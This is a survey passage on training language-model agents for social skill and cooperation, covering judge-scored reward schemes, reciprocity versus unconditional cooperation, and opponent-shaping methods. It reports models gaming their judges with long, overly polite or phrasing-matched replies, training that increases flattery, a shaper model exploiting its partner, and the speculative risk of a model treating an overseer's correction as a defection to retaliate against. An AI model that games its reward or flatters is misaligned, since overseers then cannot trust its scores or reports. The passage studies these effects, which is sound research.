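Rating remarks in hindsight made a large difference. On the 14 hardest scenarios, a model that only imitated GPT-4o's conversations scored 6.76 out of 10 for achieving its goal, and the full method scored 7.81. When GPT-4o rated the remarks without seeing how the conversation continued, the score was 6.69, no better than imitation. When every remark received the same goal score, the model's score fell to 5.61.

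*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains on whole conversations, usually 10 to 20 turns long. After each turn, a judge writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six qualities, such as progress towards the goal, tact and staying in character. The score for each quality is the share of its criteria passed. The judge also weights the qualities, favouring rapport early in the conversation, the goal in the middle and a balance of the two at the end. The final turn earns a further reward for the outcome.

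PPO then spreads the credit across turns. Its critic, $V$, predicts the reward still to come from the current state $s_t$ of the conversation. The immediate credit for a remark with reward $r_t$ is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Suppose the critic predicts 0.4 before an apology and 0.6 after it, and the apology earns 0.2. With γ = 0.95, the apology's immediate credit is 0.2 + 0.57 − 0.4 = 0.37, even though the agreement it made possible may be several turns away. The apology also gets a share of the credit from later turns, which shrinks by about 10 per cent with each turn, so credit from five turns later counts for about 60 per cent.

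With GPT-5.5 as its partner, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model achieved its goal in 52.5 per cent of conversations before training and 63.3 per cent after training with this method. Training with GRPO instead produced a rate of 53.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues explain that GRPO compares rewards with an average for the whole group of conversations, although at the same turn one conversation may be close to agreement and another may have broken down. Without the turn-by-turn scores, the model reached 53.2 per cent.

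The reward for tact mainly affected the relationship score. When Wang and colleagues trained a model without it, the model still achieved its goal 61.8 per cent of the time, but its relationship score fell from 0.516 to 0.401, below the untrained model's 0.458.

### Pleasing the judge

A model trained on a judge's scores may learn what earns high scores instead of how to deal with people. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small judge learned to write long, repetitive and excessively polite replies. Filters stopped some of these tricks, but a reward based on length led to new ones. The tricks worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, a stronger judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that raised its score just by matching the judge's phrasing, but its accuracy at finding defects did not change.

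Yu and colleagues reply that their model improved on imitation with all five judges and all five partners they tried. This rules out a trick that works only on GPT-4o, but the gain may still come from a weakness that several language models share. The gain also depended on the partner. It was 1.48 points with GPT-4o and only 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The human ratings are better evidence than the GPT-4o ratings, and they show a smaller gain. Compared with training on the goal score alone, the full method raised the GPT-4o rating from 7.21 to 7.81 but the human rating only from 5.80 to 5.89. The trained model also became worse at keeping secrets, which the reward did not cover. Across all 90 scenarios, its secret-keeping score fell to −0.61, compared with −0.09 for the model trained by imitation.

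Wang and colleagues compared their judges' ratings with those of three people on 100 conversations. The correlation was 0.93 for achieving the goal, 0.95 for the relationship and 0.82 for individual turns. It is also hard to get a good goal rating through politeness alone, because the judge must find a quotation in which the partner clearly agrees. These are strong results, but training pushes a model towards the cases where the judges and people disagree. Comparing agreement between the judges and people before and after training would be more informative than one overall correlation.

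The board-game scenario shows that even a strict judge can reward something slightly different from what matters. Before training, Ethan's model was friendly and Benjamin proposed a one-minute limit himself, so the judge scored Ethan's goal as 0. After training, Benjamin invited the others to call a timer, Ethan took up the idea, and they agreed on ninety seconds. The judge now scored the goal as 1, although Benjamin had agreed to play faster in both conversations.

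Training may also teach agents to give in. Wang and colleagues list excessive compromise among the remaining problems. On the hardest scenarios with GPT-5.5 as the partner, two of their four models achieved less of their own goal after training, while their relationship scores rose. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites related work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more likely to flatter.

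A more basic problem is that the relationship score measures whether the partner likes the agent, not whether the partner does well. *SocialRL* instructs the judge to ignore whether the partner achieved their own goal. A charming negotiator who takes nearly all the gains can therefore score highly on both the goal and the relationship. In the terms used earlier, the weight on the partner's payoff is zero. Designers could change this fairly easily by having the same judge score the partner's goal and adding that score to the reward.

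## Unconditional and reciprocal cooperation as training targets

An agent that cooperates in every round of training may be an unconditional cooperator or a reciprocal one. The two differ in their strategy, which gives the probability of cooperating after each possible history of play. This probability is always 1 for an unconditional cooperator, while for a reciprocal cooperator it is 1 as long as the partner cooperates and lower after a defection. A strategy that depends only on the partner's previous move can be written as two numbers, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the probability after the partner defected. Unconditional cooperation is (1, 1), tit-for-tat is (1, 0) and always defecting is (0, 0).

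The two kinds of cooperator differ only in the second number, which has no effect until somebody defects. Game theorists call a strategy *nice* if it is never the first to defect, so two nice players always cooperate with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that tit-for-tat does not distinguish between nice strategies. Training in which every agent cooperates does not distinguish between them either, because no reward depends on the second number. To find out which rule an agent follows, an experimenter has to pair it with a defector or insert a defection into the history.

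### The argument for reciprocity

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) sets an agent three tasks: to sustain cooperation, to resist exploitation, and to bring round a partner that would otherwise defect. Unconditional cooperation manages only the first. The argument that reciprocity can manage all three has three premises:

1. If the agent cooperates unconditionally, the partner's best reply is to defect.
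2. If the agent reciprocates, the partner's best reply is to cooperate, provided that future rounds matter enough.
3. The agent's partners will look for their best reply.

The first premise follows from the payoff table, since a partner who defects against an unconditional cooperator gets 4 points in every round instead of 3.

For the second, suppose the agent always cooperates after cooperation, and cooperates with probability $g$ after a defection. A defection then lowers its probability of cooperating in the next round by $1-g$. By the earlier calculation for players who react to defection, cooperating is the partner's best reply when

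$$\gamma(1-g) \ge \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Tit-for-tat has $g = 0$, which gives the usual threshold of 1/3 for the discount factor γ. An unconditional cooperator has $g = 1$, so no value of γ is high enough.

However, when γ exceeds 1/3, a player facing tit-for-tat also does better to cooperate after a single defection than to retaliate and start a cycle of alternating defections. A selfish learner that trains against tit-for-tat therefore has an incentive to cooperate but none to learn to retaliate. It may learn to cooperate unconditionally, having met only well-behaved partners.

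The third premise is an empirical claim, and released language models do not fit it well.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Even when all three premises hold, strict reciprocity works poorly if players sometimes defect by accident. A language model can do so if it misreads the history, or if the program misreads its reply. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection, the first copies that, and they take turns defecting until another accident. The next accident may restore cooperation or lead both to defect. In the long run, they spend equal time in each of the four possible outcomes and average (3 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2 points a round.

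Rarer errors only delay this. If each player makes an error in 1 per cent of moves, about 18 per cent of ten-round games contain at least one error, compared with about 87 per cent of 100-round games. An agent trained on ten-round games therefore gets little practice in recovering from errors.

*Generous tit-for-tat* forgives some defections at random. Let $T$ be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for cooperating alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives Per Molander's formula from 1985 for the highest safe probability of forgiving:

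$$g = \min\left\{1-\frac{T-R}{R-S},\ \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right\}.$$

With the payoffs used here, both terms equal 2/3. The condition in the previous section gives the same limit when future rounds count fully, and 0.63 when γ is 0.9. If defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points, the limit falls to 1/3. (The encyclopedia's text says 25 per cent for that case, which does not match its own formula.)

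The table shows the downside of forgiveness. The second column assumes that both players follow the rule, and the last two give average points per round against a partner who always defects.

| Probability of forgiving | Retaliations after one accident | Defector gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | Continue until another accident | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2 on average | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 on average | 3 | 0.33 |
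| 1 (unconditional) | None | 4 | 0 |

If an agent forgives two-thirds of defections, a defector earns as much as a cooperator, so it makes sense to choose a lower rate. Forgiving one-third ends most cycles of retaliation quickly and still leaves defectors earning one point less per round than cooperators.

An agent that remembers more rounds can be more forgiving of isolated mistakes. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) works out which nice strategies make full cooperation the best reply. If an agent only counts defections over the last $n$ rounds, each defection must lower the agent's probability of cooperating by at least $1/(3n)$ with these payoffs. An agent with a two-round memory can therefore cooperate with probability $5/6$ after one defection and $2/3$ after two.

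Forgiving every isolated defection leaves an agent open to exploitation. Tit-for-two-tats, a popular remedy for noise, retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a partner who defects every second round never triggers retaliation and averages 3.5 points. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* nevertheless describes the strategy as resistant to exploitation. It did beat tit-for-tat in a tournament that altered a tenth of all moves, so it can do well when opponents are not looking for this weakness.

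Forgiving strategies do not always win either. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) simulated the evolution of simple strategies in a noisy game where players take turns. Some populations settled on a cooperative mixture dominated by a forgiving strategy, but others settled on permanent defection or *grim trigger*, which never cooperates again after one defection.

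Language models can resume cooperating after a defection if they are given a reason to. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that GPT-4 did so when told in the prompt that players sometimes make mistakes. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent raised its quantity to 5 after the experimenters simulated a defection, and returned to the cooperative quantity of 3.75 once the opponent made amends. The paper presents the increase as punishment. But 5 is also the quantity each player would choose if both maximised their own payoff, so the agent may have stopped cooperating without trying to punish its opponent.

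### Judging a partner by results

Tit-for-tat has to know what the partner did. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, designed a reciprocal agent that needs only its own rewards. It first learns two policies, a selfish one by training on its own reward and a cooperative one by training on the sum of both players' rewards. During a game, it plays the cooperative policy as long as its average reward stays above

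$$T = (1-\alpha)\rho_{CC} + \alpha\rho_{CD}.$$

$\rho_{CC}$ is the agent's average reward when both players cooperate, $\rho_{CD}$ is its average reward when only it cooperates, and α sets how lenient it is. In the prisoner's dilemma, these averages are 3 and 0, so an α of 0.1 gives a threshold of 2.7.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run guarantees for games in which average rewards settle down regardless of the starting point. A partner who always cooperates gets full cooperation. A partner who pushes the agent's average reward below the threshold ends up with no more than the payoff for mutual defection. A partner can still defect in just under a tenth of rounds and keep the agent's average above the threshold of 2.7. A partner can also apologise by giving the agent extra reward, which brings its average back up sooner.

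The method worked for small networks in a fishing game where neither agent could see the other's side of the lake. It also worked in a version of the video game Pong where scoring earned 1 point and cost the opponent 2. Against a defector, the agent ended up 4.6 points worse off than if it had defected too, compared with 18.4 for an unconditional cooperator.

Peysakhovich and Lerer then made each loss rarer but larger, with a 10 per cent chance of losing 20 points. The agent's shortfall grew to 12.2, because it lost no points on most of the defector's shots and detected the defection too late. An earlier method, from *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), evaluates each action by its expected consequences instead of waiting for the actual ones. An agent using this method had a shortfall of only 3.1, but it must see its partner's actions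 and predict their effects accurately. It also cooperated less well with a copy of itself.

### Strangers and bystanders

Retaliation deters only partners whom the agent will meet again and recognise. In a single meeting, tit-for-tat cooperates and loses to a defector, as an unconditional cooperator does. A defector who can return under a new name can exploit tit-for-tat this way every time.

A public record of a partner's past cooperation can partly replace personal experience with that partner. In *SODE*, a set of tests of how language models treat partners, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play single rounds against strangers with public scores for past cooperation. The three reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the difference for the two ordinary instruction-tuned models was 37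 points. But when nobody would see their choice, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with a perfect score than against those just below it, so a reputation for always cooperating can attract exploitation.

In groups, retaliation can hurt players who cooperated. In the public goods game with four players and a doubled pot, an agent that withholds its 10 points to punish one free rider deprives each of the other three players of 5, so two thirds of the damage falls on players who contributed. Fining only the free rider avoids this, but in the orchard experiments of Hughes and colleagues, fines took a lot of reward away from the group.

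### The case for unconditional cooperation

If an agent mostly deals with copies of itself, or with people it is meant to help, nearly every defection it sees will be a mistake, and retaliating makes both sides worse off. This is a good argument against strict tit-for-tat, but a weaker one against generous tit-for-tat. With errors in 1 per cent of moves, unconditional cooperators average 2.98 points a round with each other in a long game. Generous agents that forgive a third of defections average 2.94, but they score about 0.65 points more than unconditional cooperators against a defector. They score higher overall once more than about one partner in 18 is a defector.

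Predictability is a better reason to prefer unconditional cooperation. A user knows in advance what the agent will do, and a faked record of defections cannot make it defect against an innocent partner. A reciprocal agent can harm someone just because it misread what happened.

Training an agent to retaliate also means rewarding it for deliberately making someone else worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, retaliating is just choosing one of two labels. But a model that generalized retaliation beyond the game might put less effort into helping a rude user, or treat a correction from its overseer as a defection. This is speculative, but such behaviour would do far more harm than losing a few points to a defector.

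Someone still has to limit the losses when a partner cheats. The agent could stop dealing with that partner or refer the dispute to a person. Refusing to deal with cheaters makes the agent's cooperation conditional, so strictly unconditional cooperation is a reasonable target only where other people or rules protect the agent's principal.

### Which rewards lead to which target

Simple prosocial rewards mostly favour unconditional cooperation, because they count the partner's welfare however the partner has behaved.

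| Reward | What it favours in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| Own payoff, one round at a time | Defection |
| Own payoff, with credit for later rounds | Cooperation only if the partner reciprocates |
| Sum of payoffs, one round at a time | Unconditional cooperation |
| Own payoff plus more than a third of the other's | Unconditional cooperation |
| *Homo moralis* with κ above 1/3 | Unconditional cooperation |
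| Inequity aversion with β above 1/4 | Doing what the partner is expected to do, if the agent is confident enough |
| Penalty for defecting against a cooperator | Either kind of cooperation |
| Own payoff with that penalty, one round at a time | Copying the partner's last move |

Training an agent to maximize the sum of the players' payoffs can have a different effect when that sum includes later rounds, because retaliation may then raise the total by leading the partner to cooperate. Other training algorithms teach reciprocity by accounting for how the partner learns.

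### Whether language models respond to their partners

Jung and colleagues also tested direct reciprocity in 30-round games with a payoff of 5 for defecting against a cooperator. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters and played against four scripted opponents. Two generous opponents always cooperated after the model cooperated and sometimes forgave a defection. The other two, which were extortionate, never forgave a defection and sometimes defected even after the model cooperated.

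The first measure is the model's cooperation rate with the generous opponents minus its rate with the extortionate ones. The second is how much less often the model cooperates after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. On the second measure, tit-for-tat scores 1 and an unconditional cooperator scores 0.

| Model | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after being exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +0.53 | +0.93 |
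| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B (instruction-tuned) | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (instruction-tuned) | −0.12 | −0.28 |

The reasoning models average +0.29 and +0.49, while the instruction-tuned models average −0.03 and −0.07. Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models comply passively, but the groups are very small and Olmo scored lower than Gemma on both measures.

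A high score on the first measure does not always mean good play. Against the harsher extortionist, always cooperating earns a model about 1.9 points a round, while always defecting earns 1. A model that maximised only its own points would therefore cooperate with all four opponents until near the end and score close to zero on this measure, like a passive one. Refusing to be extorted makes sense if the extortionist might change its behaviour, but these opponents followed a fixed script.

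The second measure is more informative because it compares rounds in which the model itself had just cooperated. Holding the model's last move fixed matters because *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that models' choices depended more on their own last move than on their partner's.

Some failures to reciprocate come from looking only one round ahead. Qwen3-8B sometimes estimated how likely the opponent was to cooperate, calculated that defecting would earn more in the next round, and ignored the effect on later rounds. A reminder that the best move now may not give the highest total raised Qwen3-8B's first score from 0.53 to 0.80 but barely changed Llama's.

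Larger commercial models also often fail to choose their best reply. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them in a game about a shared danger. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, the players lose everything they kept, with a probability set by the experimenters.

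In some games, the model's five partners followed a script. If they always gave nothing, the group could not reach the target, and if they always gave 4, it reached the target without the model. In both cases the model could only lose by contributing, yet none of the five models kept all its units. Across all scripts, the models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the best choice was to contribute an equal share.

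Early contributions are defensible, because the models did not know that their partners were scripted. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna gave almost nothing once the outcome was settled. But Qwen3-235B gave another 12 units on average to a pool that could no longer reach its target, and Grok 4.20 gave another 16 to one that already had. Contrary to reciprocity, Qwen also gave more in total to partners who gave nothing (30 units) than to partners who gave 4 (20 units).

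The models responded to their partners, but not in the way that would have earned them the most. The prompt never told them to maximise their own payoff. When copies of the same model played together with no risk of loss, adding that goal cut Claude Haiku's contribution from 18 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20 to 1.4. Huynh and colleagues did not test this change with the scripted partners, so some of the waste may have occurred because the prompt left out that goal.

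The same game shows how easily withholding a contribution can harm bystanders. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games, mainly because Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round. Qwen was not punishing anyone, but an agent that withheld its contribution as punishment could do the same damage.

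The third premise therefore describes many current models poorly during play, but it describes their training better. The selfish learners that Piche and colleagues trained against fixed partners did learn better replies, exploiting a cooperative model and cooperating with a reciprocal one. Even if a partner never works out its best reply during a game, it may learn that reply when its developer trains it.

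## Training methods that learn reciprocity by shaping the opponent

An agent rewarded only for its own payoff is still affected by what its partner learns, because a partner that learns to defect will lower the agent's payoff for the rest of training. Ordinary self-interested training treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment, even if the partner changes after every batch of games. Opponent shaping keeps the selfish reward but changes the update to account for how the agent's actions affect what the partner learns.

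### LOLA: anticipating the partner's next update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first method of this kind, LOLA. Let $V^1$ be the agent's expected return and $V^2$ the partner's. Both depend on the agent's weights $\theta^1$ and the partner's weights $\theta^2$. An ordinary learner adjusts $\theta^1$ to raise $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$, whereas LOLA raises

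$$V^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2),$$

which is the agent's return after the partner has taken one ordinary learning step of size η. The agent can influence that step, because its direction depends on $\theta^1$. Under the standard payoffs, the partner's cooperation is worth 3 points to the agent. If the agent becomes more likely to return cooperation, the partner's next step will move towards cooperating, and LOLA credits the agent with the points that result.

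Two LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation was worth −1 point a round and mutual defection −2. The LOLA agents averaged −1.06 points a round, while two ordinary learners averaged −1.98.

Each of these agents had only five parameters, which were its probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. LOLA's update uses a second derivative for every pairing of an agent's parameter with one of its partner's. That makes 25 derivatives for these agents, but about 5 × 10¹⁹ for two models with 7 billion parameters each. Piche and colleagues therefore consider LOLA impractical for language models. Software can avoid computing each derivative separately, but Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, point out that LOLA's estimates are also noisy and that it looks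 only one update ahead.

LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped itself. Later versions corrected this and other flaws, but most still relied on the partner's weights. *LOQA* (2024) instead uses the values that the partner assigns to its actions, which takes much less computation.

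### Advantage Alignment

That method is Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derived from two assumptions. The first is that each player learns to maximise its own return. The second is that the partner chooses action $b$ in situation $s$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^2(s,b))$, where $Q^2$ is the return that the partner can expect after that action. A larger β means that the partner favours its better actions more strongly. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the inequity-aversion formula.)

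The derivation has three steps:

1. The agent's return depends on the partner's actions, and the probabilities of those actions depend on $Q^2$. Since $Q^2$ depends on how the agent will play later, the gradient of the agent's return gains an extra term, approximately $\beta \sum_t \gamma^t A^1_t \nabla_{\theta^1} Q^2(s_t, b_t)$. Here $A^1_t$ is the agent's advantage in round $t$, which measures how much better than expected the round went for the agent.
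2. The agent can raise $Q^2$ by making later moves that are good for the partner. The ordinary policy-gradient formula expresses this as a sum over the agent's later moves, each weighted by the partner's advantage $A^2$ in that round.
3. Each of the agent's moves therefore appears once for every earlier round. Collecting these terms gives the full update:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(A^1_t + w_t A^2_t\big)\nabla_{\theta^1}\log \pi^1(a_t \mid s_t)\Big], \qquad w_t = \beta\gamma\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k.$$

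Without the term $w_t A^2_t$, this is ordinary self-interested training. The factor $A^2_t$ measures how well the current round turns out for the partner. The factor $w_t$ adds up how well earlier rounds went for the agent, with recent rounds counting more. It plays the same role as the weight $w$ in the altruistic reward $x + wy$, except that it changes with the agent's experience and can become negative, while $w$ is fixed.

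The sign of the product determines whether the extra term makes a move more or less likely. Duque and colleagues use the names in brackets.

| | This move helps the partner | This move harms the partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier rounds went well for the agent** | More likely (cooperative) | Less likely (empathetic) |
| **Earlier rounds went badly for the agent** | Less likely (vengeful) | More likely (spiteful) |

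The agent rewards the partner for whatever it did when things went well (top row) and punishes it for whatever it did when they went badly (bottom row). Both give the partner a reason to behave better in future.

### How tit-for-tat emerges

Suppose both players start out equally likely to cooperate or defect, so a round is worth 2 points on average. For simplicity, this example counts only immediate payoffs and one earlier round, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Cooperating now lowers the agent's payoff by 1 point and raises the partner's by 3, so it changes the agent's total credit by $3w_t - 1$.

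| Previous round | Agent's advantage then | Weight $w_t$ now | Credit for cooperating rather than defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +1 | 0.41 | +0.2 |
| Only the agent defected | +2 | 0.81 | +1.4 |
| Only the partner defected | −2 | −0.81 | −3.4 |
| Both defected | −1 | −0.41 | −2.2 |

The update favours cooperating after the partner cooperates and defecting after the partner defects, which is tit-for-tat. If β were below about 0.41, the agent would no longer cooperate after mutual cooperation, because $w_t$ would fall below the threshold of 1/3.

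The extra term fades once play settles, because rounds that go as expected have an advantage of about zero. By then each player faces a partner that retaliates, so even an ordinary selfish learner does better by cooperating, and the term is no longer needed.

Duque and colleagues trained small recurrent networks this way on 16-round games, and the average policy across all ten runs was close to tit-for-tat. They also proved that the method preserves Nash equilibria, because all the advantages are zero there. Mutual defection is one such equilibrium, so the method can steer learners away from it before they settle on it, but not afterward.

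β affects how the trained agents cooperate. In an orchard game with seven players, most runs with β = 0.5 produced agents that ate apples as fast as they could. With β = 1, agents guarded individual bushes and ate with moderate restraint. With β = 2, agents kept the bushes alive and earned the most as a group, but greedy agents could exploit them.

With more than two players, the update sums the other players' advantages, as *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes. It gives each advantage the same weight $w_t$, regardless of which player caused the agent's good or bad rounds. The formula therefore doesn't direct retaliation at the player responsible, a problem retaliation also has in the public goods game.

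### The version for language models

Piche and colleagues combined Advantage Alignment with the multi-agent GRPO they had used for self-interested training. They estimated both players' advantages as before, by comparing games that share the same random events, and put these estimates into the formula above. Every word the model produced in a round then received that round's credit.

This method needs far less computation than LOLA. A training run took about 6 hours on a single graphics processor for the prisoner's dilemma and 48 hours for Trust-and-Split, the same as self-interested training on those games. The method also uses the store of past opponents and the LoRA adapters described earlier.

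For each game, Piche and colleagues chose the smallest β that reliably moved training away from greedy play. If β was too large, the agents could increase the extra term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

The two bargaining games give reciprocity more to work with than a choice between two labels. If there are $q$ units of an item and the players bid $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first player gets

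$$q \cdot \frac{p_1}{\max(q,\ p_1 + p_2)}.$$

Suppose ten hats are worth 10 points each to the partner and 1 point each to the agent, and the partner bids for all ten. If the agent bids for none, the partner gets 100 points. If the agent also bids for all ten, each gets five hats, so the agent gains 5 points and the partner loses 50. A greedy bid therefore does much more harm than defection does in the prisoner's dilemma. It is also easy to recognise in Split No-Comm, where both players know all the values.

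In Trust-and-Split, the values are private during the bidding, but the game reveals both hands and both bids before the next round. A player who lied about its hand, or told the truth and then claimed all the coins, can therefore expect retaliation. The players take turns speaking first, and both can expect the better hand equally often, so giving up the coins in one round can help a player get them in another.

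### Results in self-play

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B eight times on each game, with different random seeds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents generally cooperated with each other. In Split No-Comm, they averaged 109.8 points a round, about 86 per cent of the maximum, compared with 82.5 for greedy players. In Trust-and-Split, they averaged 41.6 out of a possible 50, compared with 27.5 for greedy players. Most learned to bid close to 10 for the coins with the better hand and close to 0 with the worse one.

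In each bargaining game, two of the eight runs ended up scoring about the same as greedy players, which lowered these averages. If those two runs scored exactly what greedy players do, the other six averaged about 119 points in Split No-Comm (93 per cent of the maximum) and 46 in Trust-and-Split.

Rewarding each agent with the sum of both payoffs produced better and steadier cooperation than Advantage Alignment in Trust-and-Split, with a score of 49.9 points and hardly any variation between runs. This simpler reward would be the better choice if agents only met copies of themselves. The advantage of Advantage Alignment is that its agents hold up better against defectors, who easily exploit agents trained on the summed reward.

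A prompt telling the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked reasonably well in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the bargaining games, even though it defined cooperation and defection for those games. Training is therefore more useful in games where reciprocity requires more than copying the opponent's last move.

Piche and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered, with three runs for each version. The table shows average points per round in self-play.

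| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No past opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No grouping by random events | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the Advantage Alignment term mattered in all three games. The past opponents made a clear difference only in Split No-Comm. The grouping made a clear difference only in Trust-and-Split, where hidden hands and free conversation make returns noisy, and the model learned almost nothing without it. The grouping could not matter in the prisoner's dilemma, because the players' choices are the only source of randomness in that game.

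### Failed runs

Piche and colleagues attribute the two failures in eight runs to the instability common when several agents learn at once. Their appendix points to a more specific problem in the failed runs, where the probabilities that the text-generating software assigned to the model's words diverged from those the training software calculated. This led to bad updates, after which the model's language deteriorated and it often broke the required format. The program then had to request new replies, so these runs also got fewer updates in the same time.

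That would make the failures partly an engineering problem that better software might fix, but the smaller networks were also hard to train. Duque and colleagues found training on their bargaining game so unstable that they reported each agent's performance at its best point in training instead of at the end.

The method has worked on only one family of language models yet, Qwen, at a size far below the frontier of late 2026. Piche and colleagues also tried Olmo3 7B on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had chosen for Qwen, and all three runs broke down. After about 400 updates, the model's choice of words became much more random and its replies became malformed. Since they did not adjust the settings for Olmo, this is weak evidence that the method cannot work on it.

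### Shaping a partner that does not shape back

Advantage Alignment trains both players to shape each other. Garcia Segura and colleagues studied the case where only one player shapes the other. Their method, ShapeLLM, used two copies of Gemma2-2b-it, the small model that Tennant and colleagues trained on moral rewards.

Training consisted of trials, each with five successive games of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated its weights after every game. The shaper updated only after the whole trial, to increase its total reward over all five games. Its prompt included a count of how often each outcome had occurred so far. The shaper could therefore learn by trial and error how its play in one game affected the partner's play in the next. It needed no second derivatives and never saw the partner's weights or rewards.

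| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with changed payoffs for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cooperated less, then held its cooperation at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. The partner ended up with 0.10 points a round, although always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1. The partner may have kept cooperating because a learner that almost never defects has few chances to discover that defecting would earn it more. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of earlier play did not produce this effect, so the shaper's longer training horizon was necessary.

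In the stag hunt, the same selfish goal benefited both players, because the shaper needed its partner's cooperation and had nothing to gain from exploiting it. Nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hare, but every pair with a shaper learned to hunt the stag.

Shaping produced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only after Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. When they rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, the shaper cooperated while the partner defected, as expected from a reward that favours unconditional cooperation.

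LOLA, by contrast, left a partner that did not shape back better off. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, it averaged −1.28 points and the learner −1.54, while two ordinary learners got −1.99 in the same test. How well an ordinary learner does against a shaper therefore depends on the shaping method, and perhaps on how far ahead the shaper looks.

### Cooperation from mutual extortion

Weis and colleagues examined in stages why two selfish shapers would cooperate, even though a selfish shaper exploits an ordinary learner. They used the same kind of agents that had learned to cooperate against a varied pool of partners. These were recurrent networks with 128 hidden units, not language models.

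Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against the simple programs alone, and it learned to switch to the best reply during a game. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned extortion, cooperating just enough to make cooperation the first agent's best reply while keeping most of the gains for itself. Finally, they trained two such extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within a game and then through weight updates, until both cooperated.

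Cooperation emerged here because neither player could successfully exploit the other. With the more standard of the two training algorithms, however, some pairs of extortionists later returned to mutual defection.

Language models also adapt to what they read in the prompt, so Weis and colleagues suggest that the same approach could work for them without a shaping rule. This is plausible, and it would be much simpler than Advantage Alignment. But it would need partners that differ in ways that matter, which is easy when a strategy consists of five probabilities and much harder when it is a style of negotiating.

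### What the training has to observe

Advantage Alignment needs the partner's advantages, and therefore its rewards, throughout training but not afterward, when the agent sees only what any player would see. A developer who trains an agent against copies of that agent in a simulated game already has this information, but two companies whose agents learn from real dealings with each other would have to share it. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* argues that giving agents access to each other's rewards already builds some cooperation into the setting.

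That paper proposes an agent that predicts how its partner will respond, then estimates the partner's payoff by imagining itself in the partner's place. The agent learns one policy that adds this estimate to its own payoff and another that subtracts it, and switches between them based on the partner's behavior. The method requires only that the two players' payoffs follow the same order. However, like the reward that Mohamed and colleagues tested, it is poorly suited to Trust-and-Split.

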